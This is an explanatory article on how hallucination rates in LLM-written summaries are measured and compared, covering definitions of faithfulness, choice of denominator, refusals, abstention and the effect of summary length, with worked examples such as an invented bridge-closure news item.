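# Comparing hallucination rates when an intervention changes what the summaries say

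## How a hallucination rate is measured and what a comparison assumes

Summaries written by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes contain statements that the original text does not support. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination rate is either the share of summaries that contain at least one hallucination or the share of all statements in the summaries that are hallucinations.

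Researchers use the rate to compare models and to test ways of making a single model more reliable. In a typical test, they have the model summarise the same documents with its ordinary prompt and with a new one. If the rate falls, they credit the new prompt. But the new prompt may also have made the summaries shorter, shifted them towards other facts or brought their wording closer to that of the documents. Any of these changes alone can lower the rate, so a lower rate need not mean that the model reports the same content more accurately.

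Rates from separate studies are harder still to compare. In medical summarisation alone, published rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to the reporting checklist *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. A test of a new prompt avoids some of this difficulty because both rates come from the same set-up.

### Faithfulness and truth

The source is the document or documents that a summary condenses. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports what the summary contains, and a hallucination is any content that the source contradicts or fails to support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it first described translations unrelated to the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, but exempts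 paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document.

Faithfulness is different from truth. One of the articles that Maynez and colleagues used reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It never mentions the year of the election. A model's summary placed the election in 2016, which is correct, and the year is still a hallucination because the model did not get it from the article. Maynez and colleagues call this kind extrinsic: it adds something absent from the source. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something that is in the source. (Usage varies. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) reserves "extrinsic" for output without a basis in the model's training data.)

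Researchers differ on whether to count true additions as hallucinations. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept additions that are true and improve the summary. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, count everything the source does not entail, even if it is true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) checks each statement against the source and web pages together, so a correct outside fact passes and the result partly measures truth.

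Models can rank differently depending on what counts as a hallucination. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) had people label hallucinations in summaries by ten models, with a separate label for harmless, well-founded additions. When they counted only unwanted hallucinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate, 49%. When they also counted disputed and harmless ones, its rate was 84% and it tied for seventh. These rates are high because they picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed. An intervention that only stops a model from adding background knowledge would therefore look much more useful under a definition that counts harmless additions than under one that doesn't.

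### From documents to a rate

A hallucination rate depends on the documents being summarized as well as on the model, so measuring one starts with choosing the documents. Ravichander and colleagues used 1,278 news articles from the CNN/DailyMail collection. Vectara, a company that runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates, uses more than 7,700 texts, including legal, medical and technical ones, and finds higher rates on the longer and more complex texts.

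Next, the model tries to summarise every document under each condition being compared, such as the unmodified model and the same model with a new prompt. Some attempts produce no summary. Vectara's prompt, for example, lets a model decline when a text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara excludes these refusals from the hallucination rate. Alongside the rate, it publishes the share of texts each model summarised, because a model could lower its rate by declining the hard ones.

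Many researchers then split each summary into claims, short factual statements that someone can check one at a time. Usually another language model does the splitting. The prompt in *MaxIM* (2026) specifies complete sentences that each contain a single fact, use names instead of pronouns, and together leave nothing out. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) adds that claims must keep negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt, because a claim without them may mean something else. It also withholds the source from the splitting model so that the source cannot influence the claims. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), 4,903 summary sentences became 23,121 claims, or 4.7 per sentence, so a summary one sentence longer gives a model several more chances to be wrong.

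A judge, either a person or a model, decides whether the source supports each claim. Ravichander and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this and checked 100 of its decisions by hand; they agreed with 91. Human judges follow written rules. The rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) allow paraphrase and broader terms, and a sentence counts as faithful even if it omits details. Under rules like these, omitting information does not count against a summary.

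The last step is to calculate the rate. Ravichander and colleagues compute the share of unsupported claims in each summary and average those shares over all summaries. *Retromorphic Testing* flags a whole answer if a single claim fails. Vectara doesn't split summaries into claims. Its detection model gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The same set of summaries can have very different rates under these rules, depending on the denominator.

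### What researchers change between conditions

An intervention is whatever differs between two conditions. The simplest is a change to the wording of the prompt, which gives the model different instructions or more context without changing the model. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, gave six models seven versions of a prompt for each of eight research abstracts, producing 336 summaries. Repeating parts of the context in the prompt raised the overlap in wording between summary and abstract. They measured similarity to the abstract and did not judge individual claims, so the increase could mean that the summaries were better supported or only that they copied more.

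A decoding rule determines how the model picks each next word from the probabilities it computes. Context-aware decoding, which *PrefixNLI* (2025) uses as a baseline, computes those probabilities twice, once with the document in the prompt and once with a placeholder in its place. It then favours the words that the document makes more likely.

In activation steering, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) describes it, the researcher shifts the model's internal state along a chosen direction while the model computes its next word, leaving the trained weights unchanged. Researchers commonly find this direction by subtracting the average state on one group of examples from the average on a contrasting group.

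Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to mark the unfaithful passages in more than 100,000 summaries, then trains models to make faithful summaries more probable and the marked passages less probable. *TrueBrief* (2026) trains on pairs made up of a good summary and a copy with planted errors. The errors must not change the summary's style, because the model may otherwise learn to imitate the style of the good summaries and ignore their accuracy. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several candidate summaries of a dialogue and training favours the ones that score best.

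A retrieval pipeline adds steps around the model, typically one that fetches or extracts relevant passages before the model writes and sometimes one that checks the result. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, a preset list of items for heart-failure patients determines what the system extracts from the record and what the summary covers, so this intervention changes content by design.

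### One source and two summaries of it

An invented news item makes the differences easy to see.

> The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge from 3 March. An inspection in January found cracks in two of its supports. The bridge opened in 1931 and had its last major repairs in 1988. The council expects the repairs to cost £2.4 million, of which the county will pay half. It expects the bridge to reopen after about eight months. About 6,000 vehicles cross it each day. During the closure drivers will have to take the ring road, which adds roughly ten minutes to the trip. Pedestrians and cyclists can use a temporary footbridge. The bus company will publish a new timetable for route 14 next week. Councillor Dana Price, who voted against the closure, said nobody had asked the shopkeepers.

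Suppose that a model with its ordinary prompt writes the following detailed summary.

> Harwick's council has agreed to shut the Mill Lane crossing for about eight months from 3 March, after inspectors found damage to two of its supports. The county will pay the full repair bill, which the council puts at £2.4 million. About 6,000 vehicles a day will have to take the ring road, which will add around ten minutes to each journey. Councillor Dana Price opposed the closure and warned that local shops would lose trade.

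A researcher then adds an instruction to include only what the model is sure of, and the model writes a brief one.

> The Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge from 3 March. An inspection in January found cracks in two of its supports.

Here are the claims in the two summaries, each checked against the source. A dash means the summary does not contain the claim.

| Claim | Detailed summary | Brief summary |
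|---|---|---|
| The council decided to close the bridge | supported | supported |
| The decision came on Tuesday | – | supported |
| The closure starts on 3 March | supported | supported |
| It will last about eight months | supported | – |
| Inspectors found cracks or damage in two supports | supported | supported |
| The inspection took place in January | – | supported |
| Repairs will cost £2.4 million | supported | – |
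| The county will pay the full bill | contradicted: it pays half | – |
| Some 6,000 vehicles a day must take the ring road | supported | – |
| The detour adds about ten minutes | supported | – |
| Price opposed the closure | supported | – |
| Price warned that shops would lose trade | not in the source | – |

The detailed summary makes ten claims, two of which are unsupported, and the brief one makes five, all supported. The per-claim rate, unsupported claims divided by all claims, falls from 20% to zero.

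The two summaries also cover different facts. They share only three claims, and all three are correct in both. The detailed summary's two errors are about who pays and why Price objected, which the brief summary doesn't mention. Comparing the two summaries doesn't show whether the new instruction would have helped the model get either fact right.

The summaries also differ in wording. The brief one copies the first two sentences of the source word for word, which leaves almost no room for error. The detailed one changes "close" to "shut", "bridge" to "crossing" and "cracks" to "damage". A judge who follows the rules quoted earlier would accept "damage" as a broader term, but a stricter judge might reject it. This doubt can arise only for the detailed summary, because it paraphrases.

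### What the comparison takes for granted

A researcher who reads the fall from 20% to zero as a gain in faithfulness has to assume that the summaries in both conditions make a similar number of claims, on facts that are equally easy to get right. The researcher also has to assume that the judge passes the same share of unsupported claims and rejects the same share of supported ones in both conditions. An overall accuracy figure, such as the 91% that Ravichander and colleagues report, does not establish that these error rates are equal, because it does not show how the mistakes divide between conditions.

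Researchers commonly give every condition the same documents. Bao and colleagues arranged their summaries in groups of ten, one from each model for the same passage, to control for the characteristics of the source text. This ensures that no model gets easier passages than another, but it does not make the summaries comparable. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), summary lengths ranged from one word to 904 words. Vectara's prompt caps a summary at 20% of the original's length but sets no minimum.

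Huang and colleagues give an example in which models' summaries of the same chat differ in content. Pam tells Robert that she has to shop, cook and clean for a birthday and has no time to collect the balloons; Robert offers to go and asks her to text him the address. The baseline model, trained only on faithful summaries, includes Pam's chores but wrongly has Robert providing the address. Two of the three models that also learned from marked errors correct the address and leave out the chores. The third keeps the chores but wrongly presents them as things Pam wants Robert to help with. Average faithfulness scores rose for nearly every model and method on two of the study's three automatic measures. Those averages do not show how much of the rise came from correcting errors, such as the address, and how much from omitting content, such as the chores.

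Steering can change the text more drastically. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, added a vector associated with hallucination to one layer of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, as it began to summarise news articles. With the vector at full strength, the judge found hallucinations in 86% of summaries, and the repetition rate was below 5%. With the vector's sign reversed, the hallucination rate was 35%, but the repetition rate was 84%. A summary that keeps repeating itself contains fewer new statements that could be wrong, so the two hallucination rates describe very different kinds of text.

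Developers sometimes remove risky content on purpose. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a tool for hospitals in Taiwan whose model occasionally produced an average body temperature that was not in the patient's record. The developers tightened the prompt but judged the remaining risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs, which the software now displays directly. This was sensible engineering, but it would also lower a hallucination rate without changing how well the model handles temperatures.

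Researchers can at least measure whether an intervention changed the length of the outputs or the number of claims in them. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested a decoding rule on long answers to open questions, rather than on summaries, and found that it cut the share of unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Response length changed by no more than 0.5% and the number of claims by no more than 10%, far too little to explain the reduction. This check doesn't show whether the content changed, because a model can make just as many claims about subjects it is less likely to get wrong.

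## What the rate is divided by: summaries, sentences, claims or words

When an intervention changes the number of claims in a summary, how much the hallucination rate changes, and sometimes whether it rises or falls, depends on what the researcher divides the errors by. For example, the common measures give very different numbers for the detailed summary of the Harwick bridge story, which has four sentences, 76 words and ten claims, two of them unsupported.

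| Measure | Calculation | Detailed summary |
|---|---|---|
| Raw error count | unsupported claims | 2 |
| Any-error rate | summaries with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all summaries | 1 of 1, or 100% |
| Per-sentence rate | sentences with at least one unsupported claim ÷ all sentences | 2 of 4, or 50% |
| Per-claim rate | unsupported claims ÷ all claims | 2 of 10, or 20% |
| Errors per 100 words | unsupported claims ÷ words × 100 | 2.6 |

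The brief summary has zero on every line, so the choice of denominator doesn't affect which summary in this pair has the lower rate. It can when both conditions contain errors, as they usually do.

Some of these numbers change with the wording alone. If the model had spread the same ten claims over eight short sentences, the per-sentence rate would be 25%. If it had padded the text to 100 words without adding a fact, errors per 100 words would drop to 2.0. Padding doesn't change the per-claim rate, but that rate depends on how finely someone splits the text. A splitter could divide the ring-road claim into one about the volume of traffic and one about the route, and could separate the damage from the number of supports, which would make 12 claims and a rate of 16.7%. Both conditions therefore need the same splitter with the same instructions.

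### Better per claim and worse per summary

Let p be the probability that a claim is unsupported and n the number of claims in a summary. Assume that errors are independent, so that one error in a summary makes another neither more nor less likely. Each claim is supported with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are supported with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The any-error rate is whatever remains:

any-error rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

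The expected number of errors per summary is n × p. When that product is small, it is close to the share of summaries with at least one error, because few summaries contain a second error.

Suppose a model makes 10 claims per summary with its ordinary prompt, and 2.0% of them are unsupported. With a new prompt, it writes more tersely and makes 25 claims per summary, of which 1.2% are unsupported.

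| | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per summary | 10 | 25 |
| Words per summary | 100 | 150 |
| Per-claim rate | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Errors per 100 words | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Errors per summary | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Any-error rate | 18.3% | 26.1% |

The new prompt cuts the per-claim rate by 40%, leaves errors per 100 words unchanged, and raises the share of summaries with an error by more than 40%. All three results correctly describe the same outputs. At 1.2% per claim, the new prompt would have a lower any-error rate than the old one only if its summaries contained 16 claims or fewer. At 25 claims, it would need a per-claim rate of about 0.8% to match the old prompt's any-error rate.

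The best figure to use depends on what people do with the summaries. A hospital that sends back any summary containing an error should look at the any-error rate. An editor who corrects mistakes one by one will have 50% more to correct under the new prompt. Someone who looks up a single fact is better off with the new prompt, which also supplies 24.7 supported claims per summary, up from 9.8 with the old one.

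Dividing by the number of claims removes the most obvious effect of length, which is that longer summaries make more claims and so have more chances of error. It doesn't remove every effect of length, because p, the probability that a claim is wrong, can also rise as summaries get longer.

The formula also works for sentences. *Averaging Bias* found 4.7 claims per sentence. If 2% of claims were wrong, about 9% of such sentences would contain an error, compared with less than 5% of sentences with half as many claims. An instruction to write short sentences could therefore nearly halve the per-sentence rate without making the claims any more accurate.

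A mild version of the reversal appears in OpenAI's figures. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, which are mostly not requests for summaries. A grading model with web access picks out the factual claims in each answer and checks them for errors. OpenAI had people check claims independently, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. The claim-level rate counts both minor and major errors, while the response-level rate is the share of answers with at least one major error. The accompanying chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives both rates and the number of correct claims per answer. The last column below can be calculated from the others if OpenAI pooled the claims from all answers.

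| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

Compared with GPT-4o, o3 is very slightly better per claim and slightly worse per answer. It makes about 8.8 claims per answer against GPT-4o's 7.8, and has both more correct and more incorrect claims than any of the other three models. Both differences in performance are small, and a difference in how serious the errors were could also have produced the per-answer one.

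OpenAI itself compares gpt-5-main with its predecessor, GPT-4o, and gpt-5-main does better on every measure, but by different amounts. The claim-level rate fell by 26%, the number of incorrect claims per answer by about 38%, and the share of answers with a major error by 44%. The per-answer measures improved more partly because gpt-5-main made fewer claims (about 6.5 per answer), including fewer correct ones.

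The two rates are much further apart in other tests. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* reports figures from a later OpenAI system card, in which GPT-5 Thinking had errors in about 1.1% of claims and at least one major error in 7.3% of responses. In the earlier test, the same model's rates were 4.5% and 4.8%. Between the two publications, its claim-level rate fell by about three quarters and its response-level rate rose by about half. Comparing a rate from one card with a rate from the other could therefore suggest that the model had improved or worsened, depending on which rates were chosen.

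### Errors that come in clusters

With 4.5% of claims wrong and about 7.5 claims per answer, the formula predicts that 29% of gpt-5-thinking's answers contain an error, but OpenAI reports 4.8%. Most of the errors may have been too minor to count at the response level. Or the errors may not have been independent, and were concentrated in a few answers. The published figures aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

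Errors are likely to cluster in certain summaries because some documents are harder than others and one misreading can produce several false claims. If a model misreads a document as saying that the county will pay for the whole Harwick repair, it may also write that the council will pay nothing and that the work won't affect the council's budget. A second error in the same summary raises the per-claim rate but not the any-error rate. For a given per-claim rate and summary length, clustering therefore lowers the any-error rate.

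To allow for hard and easy documents, a researcher can give each document its own error probability pᵢ and take the average over all documents:

any-error rate = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The any-error rate also depends on how errors are spread across summaries. The new prompt's summaries have 25 claims each, of which 1.2% are unsupported on average. If one document in ten is hard, with 8.4% of claims unsupported, and the rest have 0.4%, the average is still 1.2% and there are still 0.30 errors per summary, but the any-error rate is 17.5% instead of 26.1%. That is below the ordinary prompt's 18.3% with independent errors, so the reversal disappears. In the extreme case, where every summary is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the any-error rate equals the per-claim rate regardless of length.

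This formula covers only differences between documents. If one mistake leads to the next within a summary, the calculation would need to model that too. Counting the summaries with errors directly is safer than calculating their number from a per-claim rate. Clustering of errors also makes a measured rate less certain than it would be with the same number of independent claims.

### Pooling claims or averaging summaries

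Even "the per-claim rate" can mean two things. If one summary has 1 error in 2 claims and another has 1 error in 18, pooling the claims gives 2 errors in 20, or 10%. Calculating a rate for each summary first gives 50% and 5.6%, which average 27.8%.

The pooled rate is the chance that a claim drawn at random from the whole collection is unsupported. The averaged rate is the chance that a claim is unsupported if one first draws a summary at random and then draws a claim at random from it. The averaged rate therefore gives each claim in the two-claim summary nine times the weight of a claim in the long one. Ravichander and colleagues use the averaged rate in *HALOGEN*.

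Averaging the rates of individual summaries can show an improvement even when the total numbers of claims and errors stay the same. Suppose an intervention evens out the lengths, so that each summary has 10 claims and 1 error. The pooled rate stays at 10%, but the averaged rate falls from 27.8% to 10%.

The two rates differ by an exact amount:

pooled rate = averaged rate + covariance of length and error rate ÷ average length

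Length here is the number of claims in a summary. The pooled rate is higher than the averaged rate when longer summaries have higher error rates, which makes the covariance positive, and lower when shorter summaries do, as in the example. The two rates are equal when all summaries are the same length or when length and error rate are uncorrelated. A researcher who has one rate can easily compute the other, and a large gap between them is a sign that length and accuracy are related in at least one condition.

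### Refusals and empty summaries

A model that declines to summarise a document makes no claims about it, so evaluators have to decide whether to count that document in the denominator. Suppose a model is given 1,000 articles, 900 easy and 100 hard. With an ordinary prompt, it summarises them all and hallucinates in 5% of the easy summaries and 40% of the hard ones, which makes 85 summaries with hallucinations. A cautious prompt makes it decline 80 typical hard articles and changes nothing else, so it avoids 32 of those 85 and 53 remain.

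| Treatment of refusals | Ordinary prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 85 of 1,000, or 8.5% | 53 of 920, or 5.8% |
| Count them as clean summaries | 85 of 1,000, or 8.5% | 53 of 1,000, or 5.3% |
| Count them as failures | 85 of 1,000, or 8.5% | 133 of 1,000, or 13.3% |
| Use only articles summarised under both prompts | 53 of 920, or 5.8% | 53 of 920, or 5.8% |

Only the last line shows that the model summarises no better than before, but it leaves out most of the hard articles, on which the two prompts behave so differently. A hospital or a law firm may want the refusals. In that case, 8.5% against 5.3% fairly describes how often a false summary reaches a reader, though the difference still comes from the model declining to summarise some articles.

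Vectara leaves refusals out when it calculates the rate, and its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that summarised at least 95% of the articles. When it launched the current version of the leaderboard, soon after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Refusals alone are unlikely to explain the gap. Even if Flash Lite had declined the full 5% of articles that the chart allows, and would have hallucinated in every one of those summaries, its rate on all the articles would be 8.1%, still well below 13.6%.

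Length is harder to dismiss because Vectara's rate counts summaries, not claims, so a longer summary has more chances to be counted as hallucinated. Vectara reports the average summary length in words but leaves readers to account for it. The same problem affects its finding that longer articles have higher rates. The prompt caps summaries at 20% of the article's length, which allows 200 words for a 1,000-word article and 2,000 for a 10,000-word article. At one claim per ten words and a constant error rate of 0.5% per claim, 9.5% of 200-word summaries and 63% of 2,000-word summaries would contain at least one error. The real effect is surely smaller, because models often write less than the limit and the detector doesn't check claim by claim. But some increase would appear even if long articles were no harder to summarise accurately.

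Empty outputs cause a similar problem but are harder to notice, because they may come from a crash or a decoding fault rather than a refusal. An empty summary contains no errors, so it counts as clean in an any-error rate unless someone removes it. If one in ten outputs were empty in the condition with 10 claims at 2.0%, the any-error rate would drop from 18.3% to 16.5%. The pooled per-claim rate would not change, since an empty output adds no errors and no claims. For the averaged rate, an empty output's own rate is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, and software that silently fills in a zero will lower the average. Vectara's prompt avoids some of this confusion by giving models a fixed sentence to use when they decline.

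### Abstention in question answering

Developers of factual-question tests have faced the same choice for longer and have made incompatible decisions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests knowledge without a source document, defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all answers that are not correct (incorrect, partial or missing). The rate is meant to measure how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted ignorance.

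Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy on the test, 79%, but its hallucination rate must be about 57%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. So it answers about 12% of all questions incorrectly, which is 57% of the 21% that it doesn't get right. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, 8%. A model that knows very little can still have a low rate if it declines to answer nearly every question it doesn't know.

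The rate can even rise when a model learns something. If a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 incorrectly and declines 30, its rate is 40%, or 20 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still makes 20 mistakes, but now out of 30, so its rate rises to 67%.

Readers easily mistake this figure for a share of all answers. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business* describes it that way, even though the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate it gives for Gemini 3 Pro Preview add up to 142%. The Decoder correctly describes the 88% as a share of the answers that were not right. Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of all the questions incorrectly.

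OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by all questions, including those the model declined to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, its system card reports an accuracy of 22% and a hallucination rate of 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, compared with 24% and 75% for the older o4-mini. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds the abstention rates, 52% and 1%, which make it possible to calculate the hallucination rate with other denominators, such as only the questions each model answered.

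| Incorrect answers as a share of | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

The newer model is better on every line. The error rate drops from 75% to 26% across all questions, but only from 76% to 54% among attempted questions. The two models answer about the same number of questions correctly. The biggest change is that the newer one declines half the questions, and it is still wrong more often than right when it does answer.

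A summariser can also abstain, by leaving out a fact it has low confidence in. Unlike a refusal to answer a question, this omission isn't visible in the output and isn't counted in any answer rate.

### Raw counts and missing lengths

Some researchers report the number of errors without dividing it by anything. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn hospital notes into plain-language summaries for patients. A detector marks suspect passages in a draft, the model revises them, and the researchers then train the model to prefer the revised version to the draft. Two clinicians independently marked the errors without knowing which system had written each summary, and the team resolved disagreements. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made 29 errors with an ordinary prompt and 15 after the training, a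 reduction of 48%.

Seethakantha and colleagues do not report how long the summaries were, how many claims they contained or how many summaries the clinicians read. If the trained model made as many claims as before, the per-claim rate also fell by 48%. If it made a fifth fewer claims, the per-claim rate fell by 35%, and if it made 48% fewer, the per-claim rate did not change.

There is some evidence against that last possibility. The clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which would be odd if the model had simply dropped half its content. The revision instructions call for removing or correcting unsupported passages, but also for adding important information that the draft lacks. However, the entire reduction in errors came from unsupported additions, which fell from 21 to 7, while contradictions of the notes stayed at 8. The trained model invents less, but there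 is no sign in these counts that it reports what is in the notes more accurately.

The total can also hide opposite changes in different types of error. When the model without the extra training revised its drafts using a detector called MedCat, contradictions fell from 8 to 1 but unsupported additions rose from 21 to 24. The total fell from 29 to 25, which looks like a small general improvement.

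Raw counts are most misleading when comparing models that write differently. GPT-5 made 36 errors in this study, more than the much smaller Llama model made with the same kind of prompt. GPT-5 may have been less faithful, or its summaries may have given patients more information. Its relevance rating was 4.08 against Llama's 3.23, which fits the second explanation but doesn't prove it. With counts this small, chance could also explain some of the difference.

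Researchers have not generally made length a priority in what they expect a study to report. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024, 31 of them in summarisation. It checked each for ten key details, such as the definition of hallucination, the number of annotators and their guidelines. Neither the length of the outputs nor the number of claims is among the ten, so an evaluation could report every detail and still omit both. Only eight evaluations reported all ten. Eighteen gave no guidelines, five gave no definition, and 41 did not explain how they checked the quality of the annotations. Scores for agreement between annotators were missing from 27 evaluations according to the review's text, or from 20 according to its chart.

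How annotators marked errors limits which rates a reader can calculate later. In 28 of the evaluations, they sorted outputs into categories, such as with or without a hallucination. A yes-or-no label for a whole summary gives only the share of summaries with at least one error. In 12 evaluations, they marked the passages containing errors, so a reader can count the errors and, with the texts, divide by sentences or words. Schmidtová and colleagues found released annotation data for only 20 papers. For the rest, a reader who wants a different denominator has to ask the researchers for their files.

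## Why longer summaries contain a larger share of errors

Even the per-claim rate can depend on length, because the claims that a longer summary adds are often less reliable than the earlier ones. Suppose each of the first 10 claims in a summary has a 2% chance of being unsupported, and each of the next 15 has a 4% chance. A 10-claim summary then has an expected per-claim rate of 2%, while a 25-claim summary has 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 expected errors, a rate of 3.2%. An instruction that only made the model stop after 10 claims instead of 25 would cut the per-claim rate by more than a third without making those 10 claims any more reliable.

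More generally, let R(n) be the average error probability of the n claims in a summary. If the model adds one more claim with error probability e, the new average is

R(n + 1) = R(n) + (e − R(n)) ÷ (n + 1)

A summary's expected error rate rises whenever a new claim is more likely to be wrong than the average of the claims before it. A very safe opening sentence is enough to cause this, even if errors don't become steadily more frequent, because each further claim makes the opening a smaller share of the summary.

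### Where errors fall in long summaries

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) studied where hallucinations occur by having four models summarise Wikipedia texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. (Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write; 8,000 tokens are roughly 6,000 English words.) For each text they requested a short summary of 100 to 200 words and a long one whose target length increased with the length of the text, from 200–250 words for the shortest texts to 1,600–2,000 for the longest. The models fell well short of the longer targets. For 7,000-token texts, they were asked for at least 1,400 words but averaged between 751 and 925. They also often repeated sentences or whole paragraphs. Yang and colleagues discarded the repetitive summaries, so their results describe only the better long summaries.

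A language model split each sentence into claims. An open detection model from Vectara then compared each claim with every part of the source separately, scoring support from 0 to 1, and the claim kept its highest score. Yang and colleagues divided each summary into five parts of equal length and averaged the scores in each part. These averages measure the degree of support, so a score of 0.61 doesn't mean that 39% of claims are wrong. The method may also score a correct claim too low if it combines several passages, since no single passage fully supports it, and closing sentences may well contain more claims of that kind.

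Here are the scores for long summaries of 8,000-token sources by two of the models.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Llama's score falls by 0.15 from the first fifth to the last. Mistral's dips at the end but doesn't fall steadily, and at six of the eight source lengths its last fifth scores at least as high as the average of the first four. The paper's appendix attributes the numbers in the Llama row to GPT-4o mini and lists 0.74, 0.79, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.67 for Llama, so one of the labels must be wrong. The last fifth is the weakest in both versions of the Llama row.

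The last fifth of Llama's summaries also scored below the average of the first four fifths on scientific papers, medical papers and government reports, at every source length. But it wasn't always the lowest-scoring part. On 6,000-token arXiv papers, the first fifth scored 0.69 and the last scored 0.75.

Longer summaries have a higher error rate only if their text is worse on average than the text of shorter ones. A weak ending doesn't establish this by itself, because if errors gathered in the last fifth of every summary, short or long, the overall rate would be the same at any length. Averaging the appendix's scores for short and long summaries over all eight source lengths would show whether the longer ones are worse.

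| Model | Short summaries: whole | Short: last fifth | Long summaries: whole | Long: last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Long summaries score 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01 lower for three of the four models, and 0.03 higher for Mistral. Swapping the disputed labels changes the size of the difference for GPT-4o mini and Llama, but their long summaries still score lower. So length matters for some models, though less than the drop within a single summary might suggest.

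Another measurement in the same paper shows no effect of length. GPT-4 checked Llama's long summaries sentence by sentence and gave them a faithfulness score of 83.3% for 1,000-token sources and 86.8% for 8,000-token sources, with no clear trend in between. The requested summary length grew eightfold over that range, but so did the length of the sources. This isn't a clean test of summary length, because a longer source gives a model more safe facts to choose from.

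Yang and colleagues considered whether summaries naturally have weak endings, since writers tend to put the main points first and minor ones last. They compared Llama's summaries of CNN/DailyMail news articles with human-written ones. Llama's scores fell below 0.6 in the final part, while scores for the human summaries dipped around the middle and recovered towards the end. The comparison covers only one model and one collection, but it shows that the end of a summary can be as reliable as its beginning.

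Errors are also more common later in the summary when a model summarises several documents at once. *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024) asked five models to list, as bullet points, the information on a given subtopic in two to ten news articles or conversations. Points further down the list were less often correct, for every model and every number of documents. Across the first three points, however, accuracy rose from one to the next, because models tended to open with broad introductory remarks.

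Those remarks counted as errors because Belem and colleagues define hallucination broadly, to include points that are off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. When they read the errors in summaries of two news articles by hand, fewer than 9% of each model's were outright fabrications. The drop in accuracy further down the list may therefore be due more to less relevant points than to less faithful ones.

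### Length in answers written from memory

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested length more cleanly in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the number of words requested, from 100 to 500. There was no source document, so they measured truth instead of faithfulness, checking each claim against Wikipedia and then, if that failed, against Google results. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, the share fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

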